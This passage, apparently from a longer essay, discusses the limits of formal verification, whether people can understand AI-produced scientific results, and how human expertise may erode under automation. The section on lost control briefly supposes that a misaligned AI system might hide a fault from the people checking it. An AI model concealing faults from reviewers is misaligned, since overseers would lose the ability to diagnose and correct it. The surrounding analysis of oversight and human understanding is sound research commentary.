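A proof about a program also needs a mathematical description of the machine that runs it. The proofs for the 123 libraries describe a RISC-V processor, a relatively simple design, running Linux. They don't cover most desktop computers and servers, which use the more complicated x86 design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on an x86 processor. Because the proof deals with the machine code itself, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

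Even so, somebody must trust that the description fits the chip. In real memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer that attackers have used to take over computers. A proof that assumes memory keeps what the program stores is still valid, but it doesn't apply to that machine. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification, but he says that hearing a system is "formally verified" doesn't fill him with confidence, both for such reasons and because people use the phrase for too many different things.

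These limits would be the whole difficulty for Sahai's fusion plant. AI systems could prove that the control software never crashes, and that it always shuts the reactor down before the temperature passes a set threshold, provided the plasma obeys certain equations. Lean could check every step of both proofs overnight. But the engineers would have to build and test things to learn whether the equations describe a kind of plasma that nobody has made, and whether the reactor wall will still be sound after twenty years of neutrons.

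## How results can outrun human understanding

People can check that a result is correct without learning why it is correct. Suppose engineers built Sahai's fusion plant in stages, tested every part and found that the AI's equations were right. They would have plenty of evidence that the plant works, but they still might not know why the plasma stays where it should.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, ask how much that matters. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly, such as by providing a vaccine or the structure of a protein, but never explains its answers. They think people should use the answers. But nobody could say why the vaccine works, and nobody could continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

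They make human research harder to defend by assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. A defense that holds under this assumption will still hold when the models improve. The assumption covers only skill and leaves open whether the AI pursues what people want.

Their answer is that science aims at understanding as well as knowledge, and that people have to hold the understanding themselves. They divide it into three parts:

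- **Comprehension:** people can explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits.
- **Critical assessment:** people can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary.
- **Capability retention:** the community can still exercise the skills involved without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

No single scientist has to do all this for a whole field, as long as the community does and teaches newcomers to do it too.

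A careful reader can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad as a new graduate student in 1985, until he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. Lean does the same step-by-step checking that Fortnow did in 1985, but faster and without mistakes.

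### Which tasks to hand over

Heidari and Mohseni turn their principle into a two-part test for delegating any research task to AI. First, the research community must still be able to independently understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

The test's result depends on the field. In a systematic review of medical trials, AI can find and screen the papers, because researchers gain understanding mainly by synthesizing them. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with participants is the method, so handing that relationship to AI would change the research itself. In peer review, AI can do much of the work of confirming that results reproduce, but a named human reviewer should understand a paper's central argument before recommending it.

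Many such rules would be impossible to enforce, since nobody can see whether a researcher formed an opinion before asking a chatbot for one. Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely on occasions when scientists already question one another, such as examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. Their standard is whether people can answer for the work without AI. In their own paper, they disclose that Claude drafted several passages and first suggested the wording of the two-part test, which they adopted with minor changes. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend the test themselves.

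People would need to direct research even if an AI knew exactly what everyone valued. Heidari and Mohseni compare choosing research questions to an election. An AI that could predict the winner with certainty still couldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They concede that the comparison makes science look somewhat more democratic than it is, because scientists and funders choose most questions today with little input from anyone else. They would welcome an AI that gathered the public's preferences and proposed a research agenda, provided people kept real authority to reject it.

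### Verified results, understood results

A *verified result* is one whose correctness somebody has checked by an accepted method. An *understood result* is a verified result that people can also explain, defend and contest. If AI output grows faster than people can absorb it, the share of verified results that anyone understands will fall, and Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap:

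- **Labelling:** authors who report an AI-found result state whether any person can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence:** authors who build on a result that nobody understands say so.
- **Building understanding:** funders and universities treat the work of explaining such results as research in its own right.
- **Priority:** researchers start with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others rely on, and results that affect decisions about human purposes.

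Some writers already follow the dependence rule informally. A post on Computational Complexity (2026) about several newly refuted hypotheses, dated 1 November 2026, opened with the explicit assumption that the proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic were correct.

The labels would help only if authors knew what they understood, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three illusions that could mislead scientists who trust AI tools. Under an "illusion of explanatory depth", a scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy believes the model explains it. Under an "illusion of exploratory breadth", scientists think they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit AI tools. Under an "illusion of objectivity", they forget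 that a tool carries the assumptions of its training data and developers. In each case, scientists could understand less without noticing, even as they produce more.

Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, draw on earlier experiments. In one, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about the phenomenon itself. In others, people mistook what they could find on the internet for what they knew. The participants were mostly members of the public, and professional scientists have more practice at noticing what they don't know. The evidence from science itself mainly concerns the loss of breadth. Hao and colleagues later found that AI-assisted research covers a slightly narrower range of topics. An illusion of depth is easy to correct, because people who have to explain aloud,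 step by step, how something works usually soon discover that they can't. This is a good reason to prefer an oral examination to a label that authors write for themselves.

### From lost understanding to lost control

Heidari and Mohseni value understanding partly for its own sake, and a reader who doesn't share that taste could regard its loss as sad but harmless. They also have a practical argument, which connects understanding to control:

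1. People can't correct a mistake that they can't diagnose.
2. They can't diagnose mistakes in something they don't understand.
3. They can't rely on an AI system to judge itself.

Each step of this argument is true only under certain conditions. If every step is true, people who no longer understand what their AI systems produce can no longer correct it.

People often correct problems without diagnosing them. Governments took the sedative thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s after doctors linked it to malformed limbs in newborn babies, about half a century before biochemists learned how it caused them. Nobody needed to know the mechanism, because the harm was visible and patients could manage without the drug. A country that finds a design fault in its power grid can't just stop using the grid, so someone has to diagnose the fault in order to repair it. Diagnosis therefore becomes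 more necessary as people grow more dependent on a technology and have fewer alternatives to it.

Diagnosis also takes less understanding than the argument suggests. Psychiatrists can't fully explain how lithium steadies a patient's mood, but they can recognise lithium poisoning, measure the level in the blood and cut the dose. They learned this over decades of treating patients, some of whom were harmed. But this experience covers only failures that have already happened. With a new kind of machine that has never failed, engineers have to reason from how it works, and if they don't know that, they have very little basis for a diagnosis.

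AI systems may not be reliable judges of their own work, because evidence shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, and a misaligned system might hide a fault. But people can also use experiments and proof checkers. Heidari and Mohseni claim only that a check must not depend entirely on the systems being checked, and that human understanding is necessary until someone can independently confirm that AI is reliable and shares human aims. They accept that this practical reason for human understanding would be weaker if researchers solved alignment and could show that they had.

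The argument also has a gap, because people can fail to understand an AI system's results and still be able to correct the system. If an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis and no mathematician ever understood the proof, Anthropic could still switch the model off. Loss of understanding leads to loss of control when people use the results to run or oversee AI, or can't do without what they have built on them. Alignment research is the clearest case. If AI invented a method for testing whether AI systems are safe, and nobody understood the method, people would rely on it to judge each new system without being able to check the method itself. A theorem about prime numbers carries no such risk, so the level of concern should depend on how a result is used rather than how difficult it is.

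### Sahai's reserve

The fusion plant meets nearly all of these conditions, since it would be new, dangerous and, once a country relied on it, very hard to give up. Sahai is content for AI, rather than people, to prove mathematical guarantees about the plant if it does so more reliably. But a theorem holds only within a model, so he wants people who understand the model, the experiments behind it and how wrong it might be. They could then think of safety questions that nobody had asked the AI.

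Suppose the AI proves that the reactor wall never gets hotter than 1,200 degrees. Someone who understands the model, and not only the theorem, might know that the model treats the plasma as pure even though atoms from the wall will slowly contaminate it, and that nobody has measured the effect for longer than a month. That person can ask for a longer test, or for a wall that would survive 1,500 degrees.

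Sahai proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve", communities of mathematically trained people whom society can call on when AI produces something consequential. Many research groups would each spend a term or a year learning one set of AI ideas with AI's help. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quoted in Tao (2026), Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences likewise expects that assessing the reliability of AI results and developing mathematical understanding will remain essential human work.

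Sahai argues that even if AI makes each person far more effective, the work of understanding has to be shared among many people, because deep understanding takes time and people can only work at a pace they can sustain. He doesn't estimate how many people or how much money this would take. He is also recommending more jobs for people like himself, and the British report likewise recommends more jobs for people like those who wrote it, although that doesn't make either recommendation wrong. His other reason for wanting a reserve would hold even if human reviewers never caught an error. He thinks people should be able to weigh the alternatives and decide what sort of world they are building, and they can't do that if none of them can understand the reasons.

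### The case for using what nobody understands

Scientists have always relied on things they don't understand. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result of his own field, even after hearing its authors lecture on it. He trusted them and others who he hoped had read it. If trusting a reliable expert is good science, trusting an even more reliable machine seems to be good science too.

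Heidari and Mohseni reply that a human expert belongs to the community, so others can question the expert and hold them responsible. The point about questioning is no longer very persuasive, because an AI will answer questions about a proof at any hour, which Fortnow counts among the advantages readers now have. Heidari and Mohseni's stronger argument is historical. When most scientists stopped doing calculations by hand, toolmakers, specialists and teachers kept the knowledge. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. The computer checked more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program, whereas an AI can find a proof whose strategy no person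 has ever understood.

Medicine offers harder examples. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and refusing it until they did would have been cruel. Heidari and Mohseni would likewise let doctors use any treatment that passes clinical trials while researchers keep looking for the explanation. But anaesthetists treat one patient at a time, see within minutes if something is wrong, and can turn off the gas. Their success is good evidence for using unexplained results under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence for using them in a terawatt power plant, which can't first be tested on a few hundred people the way a treatment can.

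Delay also leads to deaths. If a new treatment would save a thousand people a month, 12,000 would die during a year spent understanding it before anyone may use it. Labelling the treatment and using it at once would prevent most of those deaths. The choice is harder when research would go faster if people stopped trying to follow it. Heidari and Mohseni allow this on an "urgent-need track", under four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, those affected or their representatives decide democratically, researchers disclose the decision, and the results get priority for later study. They admit that some discoveries would still be delayed, because money spent on explaining results can't pay for finding new ones. The track would also be difficult to keep narrow. The stakes of most fatal diseases are exceptional to the people who have them, and if every cancer laboratory qualified, a large part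 of medicine would be exempt.

The objection with the most data behind it is that human involvement can make decisions worse. The main evidence, which Sahai himself links to, is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

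Adding the AI improved people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when they had been better than the AI, but adding a person lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI had been better. Two tasks from one of the experiments show this pattern.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

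A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, and that people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

Better AI hasn't removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents review 420 newer papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

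People can also fail to correct an AI when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, with the most experienced doing best.

These experiments are a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every AI decision. A person who understands less than the AI will tend to approve its errors and overrule some of its good answers. The experiments are a weaker argument against human understanding, because people improved on the AI only in the tasks where they were better than it. They also scored many small decisions with known answers, so they couldn't measure the value of having someone who can find a rare fault in a system that millions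 of people depend on. The results favour something like Sahai's division of labour, in which AI does the calculations and people study the assumptions.

### Catching up in the autumn of 2026

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They say that solving famous problems was only ever a proxy for understanding. It used to be a good proxy because a solution almost always required a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could go into a textbook. AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, and that AI's ideas will never reach their full potential unless mathematicians are willing to work on them.

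Mathematicians have been willing so far, and some have been very quick. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether *n* yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of simple conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps, and the hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* however small *c* is.

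Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that by 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, which use a slower version of the method to make the idea easier to see. OpenAI also arranged for three leading theorists to verify and study its proof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT had been "invaluable" in exploring the problem. The process the medallists describe used to take years, but this time it took about a month.

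In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its AI had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers have no enormous advantage over ordinary ones. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that experts had already read and understood the proof, and that four of them had written an exposition. They may have had a head start, since Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks. The four also knew the problem well, having earlier proved a special case, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, had not yet understood the proof and no longer considered himself an expert on the problem.

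Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a paper on 23 November that gives the fastest possible kind of non-random method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas entirely. Before publishing, they verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it, so at least three people could explain the result when it appeared.

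These cases are encouraging, but they were also the most likely to succeed. Each concerned a famous problem, and specialists dropped other work to read the answer. The answers were also short enough for people to retell. By contrast, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of that proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

The day after OpenAI released its 372 results in October, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for most of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and its central construction seemed "alien" to her. When she asked an OpenAI model what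 one part of the proof was supposed to achieve, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

OpenAI seems to have taken the complaints seriously. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of its late-October results. This is close to what Sahai wants, though so far it covers only three discoveries.

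### A hundred times as many results

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 mathematicians each spend a fifth of their time on AI results, and that a group of four needs half a year of full-time work to understand one properly. Each result then takes two person-years of work, so the mathematicians can understand about 1,000 results a year, even if AI output keeps growing.

| AI results per year | Share understood | Share understood if AI help makes people ten times faster |
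|---|---|---|
| 400 | All | All |
| 4,000 | 25% | All |
| 40,000 | 2.5% | 25% |

Mathematicians can easily keep up with 400 results a year, about the size of OpenAI's October release. If there were 40,000 a year, they would understand only one in forty, and keeping up would take 400,000 mathematicians instead of 10,000. Even if they read ten times faster, three quarters of the results would remain unexplained. There is also no obvious reason for AI output to stop growing at that point, while human reading speed probably has a limit.

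The table is too pessimistic because it treats every result as separate. Forty thousand theorems might rest on a few hundred new ideas, and anyone who learned the ideas would understand most of the theorems. AI could also do much of the explaining. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI can't write exposition or build theories will be disappointed. A good textbook by an AI would serve students as well as one by a person, provided somebody read it and could catch its mistakes.

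People don't need to understand every result. If one in a hundred goes into a power plant, a medicine or a method for overseeing AI, mathematicians have to explain only 400 of the 40,000, and they have more than enough time for that. Heidari and Mohseni's priority rule therefore helps more than any increase in reading speed, but somebody has to pick the right 400. A computer can easily count how many later papers use a result, but judging whether its failure would be dangerous requires some understanding of the result and a good understanding of the machine that relies on it. Outsiders can't do either when a company uses a result in secret.

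Catching up with AI's results looks harder outside mathematics. O'Donnell needed only the paper and two days, but a group trying to understand a new kind of plasma would need a reactor. In mathematics, catching up also depended on people who knew the problems before AI solved them. The four who explained the Aaronson-Ambainis proof had worked on the conjecture, and Impagliazzo and Paturi had known theirs for 27 years.

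## How human expertise could decline

Like mathematics, other fields rely on people who have worked on the same problems for years, and they could lose this expertise in two ways. Experts may forget what they no longer practise, and beginners may never learn it because AI does the work that used to train them. There is some evidence of both, but so far it is limited relative to the level of concern.

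### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described both problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with only a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the process swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. But people take over only when something has already gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

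The ability to diagnose faults fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't easily replace that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant has just been doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

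People can't simply watch more carefully, either. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Managers traditionally made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it, so that operators don't notice until it is too late.

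The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

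Bainbridge was writing about people who control physical processes as they happen. A mathematician checking an AI's proof has weeks rather than seconds and can look things up, so slowed reactions matter much less. The argument about diagnosis still applies, because looking things up helps only people who know what to look for.

### An equation for expertise

Catalini and colleagues, who modelled how AI output can outrun checking, also have an equation for how the stock of human expertise, *S*, changes:

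dS/dt = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1 − γ) − d × S

T_e is the time people spend studying, T_m is the time they spend on real work that AI can take over, and T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice. σ (sigma) is the fidelity of the simulator, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). The exponent γ (gamma) is the weight of theory in the skill, so it is high for theoretical physics and low for running a business. δ is how efficiently people learn, and *d* is the share of expertise lost each year, which for a whole profession would include losses from retirement.

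The model multiplies study by practice, so people who get no practice gain no expertise, however much they study. If γ, the exponent on practice, is 0.5, cutting practice by 90% cuts the gain by about two thirds. Once AI is cheaper than a junior employee, firms have a reason to push practice (T_m) towards zero. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Missing Junior Loop". Juniors who no longer work beside an expert also can't see which details the expert ignores.

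The equation assumes that experts learn nothing from checking AI's work, although someone who finds a fault in an AI's design has surely learned something. AI might also raise δ by teaching people better. The paper doesn't estimate the equation for any real profession, so the equation doesn't show how fast expertise will fall.

A hypothetical example can show why a decline in human expertise would be hard to see. Suppose a profession has 3,000 experts with 30-year careers. Each year, 100 retire and 100 beginners complete five years of training. Employers then cut new trainees from 100 a year to 20, while AI raises each expert's output by 10% a year.

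| Year | Experts | Output with AI | Output without AI | Output lost if AI is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 161 | 100 | 38% |
| 10 | 2,600 | 225 | 87 | 61% |
| 20 | 1,800 | 404 | 60 | 85% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 582 | 33 | 94% |

Output rises every year, and even the number of experts stays the same for the first five years, because earlier trainees are still finishing. If employers restored training in year 20, the first extra experts would be ready five years later, and the 1,800 remaining experts would have to find time to teach them. The table is optimistic in leaving out anything these experts have forgotten, but its four-fifths cut in training is far more drastic than anything seen so far.

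### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. The centres still did some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction, which made the study close to an unplanned withdrawal test.

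Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study of 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when working without it afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

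The centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, so doctors could not have chosen to do the easy cases without it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so other changes at the centres that winter could have contributed to the result. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

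The data also end in March 2022, only months after the AI was introduced, so the study shows that experienced doctors got worse at something they could already do, but not that the loss lasted. Doctors who are used to a machine pointing things out may look less hard when it is off, and they might recover within a week of being told about it. A study by Okumura and colleagues points the other way, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats it as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from working with such systems.

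### Programmers who learned less

Beginners face a different problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied it in a randomised experiment. Fifty-two programmers attempted two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. That is a large difference, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, which is probably how they learned to find them.

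Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. The four who had it write all the code finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took about 22 minutes and averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. Two had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more regardless of how they used the AI.

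The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment shows weaker learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. It also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to weaken learning more, since people don't have to think up questions for them. An earlier experiment with novice programmers, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm. A week after training, those who had used an AI code generator did slightly better without it than those who had trained without one, though the difference could have been due to chance.

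*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work generally improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who had reached one of these competitions, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice even tended to do better when AI was not allowed. This suggests that contests without AI select for people who use it to learn rather than to avoid learning, although the study can't prove this.

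Someone who looked only at finished programs could not tell the two kinds of user apart. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that most data on AI use have the same limitation, because they track how people apply skills they already have and reveal very little about whether they are forming new ones. Testing people without AI also takes some care. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

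### Fewer first jobs

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the first group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the second. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

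Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. The three economists' summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that young people are losing ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers are gaining in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice and mentoring. If that continues, employers will want more people with practical knowledge while training fewer of them.

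Critics doubt that AI caused the fall in entry-level hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet show in a paper published by the think tank EIG (2026) that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Others blame higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies or the pandemic, as Fortune reports. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

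Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop counts as employed, even though they aren't learning to program at work.

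The future supply of experts depends less on why employers stopped hiring beginners than on how long they go without hiring them. If the number of trainees in the table fell by 19% instead of 80%, the profession would still have 2,525 experts after 30 years, 16% fewer than at the start, which would be a shortage rather than a collapse. The exposed occupations also include customer service, and few of the people who supervise power plants or AI systems learn their trade there.

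### Can AI train people faster?

AI might make up for some of this by teaching. Catalini and colleagues hope simulated practice, the T_sim in their equation, will help, since AI could give a trainee surgeon or engineer a thousand rare cases in a year. Nobody has tested this on expertise that takes a decade to acquire, but three randomised trials of teaching with AI in schools and universities reported gains of very different sizes in 2026.

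| Trial | Design | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms; eight weeks of mathematics | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | 18 middle schools; two years of remedial mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| 19 universities | Classes with AI tools designed by instructors, compared with classes without them | +0.32 |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain in Sierra Leone large enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Teachers planned each lesson, had pupils work in pairs with the company's AI tutor, and then led a class discussion. Only 5% of the conversations with the tutor were mainly attempts to get answers. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google was testing its own product, although it hired an outside firm to write the tests. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone,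 so the tutor may have helped more there than it would elsewhere.

The Tennessee pupils used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints rather than answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found gains similar to those from the same exercises without AI. Pupils mostly ignored the tutor. The typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

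The largest learning gain was in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), where students mostly took supervised pen-and-paper exams, so AI couldn't answer the questions for them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations, so the true gain could be much smaller than the one measured. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

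AI can teach, but students have to do some of the thinking. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that a tutor's value depends on whether it is structured to make students learn from their mistakes.

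An employer who wants a report quickly has little reason to provide that structure. Juniors used to learn while doing paid work, but once AI does that work, someone has to pay for their practice. A firm may be reluctant to do so because the trainee can then leave for a competitor. All of these trials also tested material with known answers, so they don't show whether AI can teach a young engineer to sense that a design is wrong when every number looks fine.

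### Pilots and pocket calculators

Aviation has dealt with fading pilot skills for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never worked out what was happening. The plane hit the sea just over four minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators noted that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

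American rules have since required airline pilots to practise in simulators the skills they seldom use when flying on autopilot. They have to fly departures and arrivals by hand, cope with unreliable speed readings and recover from a stall. This is roughly what Bainbridge recommended. It is practical because airlines have good simulators, a manageable list of known emergencies, and regulators who can ground a pilot for missing the training.

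Most adults have forgotten how to do long division, and this has done them very little harm. If a calculator fails, they can use the one on their phone, made by a different company. People who can still estimate will often notice an answer that is ten times too large. Thousands of engineers know how calculators work, and anyone who needs long division can relearn it in an afternoon.

Losing a skill matters for control when people need it to judge, redirect or stop a system and can't recover it, or find someone who still has it, before serious harm is done. Pilots and calculator users have both handed a skill to a machine, but only the pilots may need theirs back within minutes, with nobody else to turn to. A skill can be important in ordinary work without mattering much for control. The Polish doctors' skill is very important to their patients, but a hospital could switch off its AI at any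 time and retrain its doctors, so losing the skill would harm patients without reducing human control. The ability to find errors in code matters more for control, because people need it to oversee the AI systems that write most of the code in AI companies, including code for the next systems.

Society can keep such a skill without everyone having it. A few thousand people who practise regularly might be enough for a power grid, and a few hundred for a rare kind of reactor, provided they can be reached in time and can teach others. That would cost far less than keeping whole professions working by hand.

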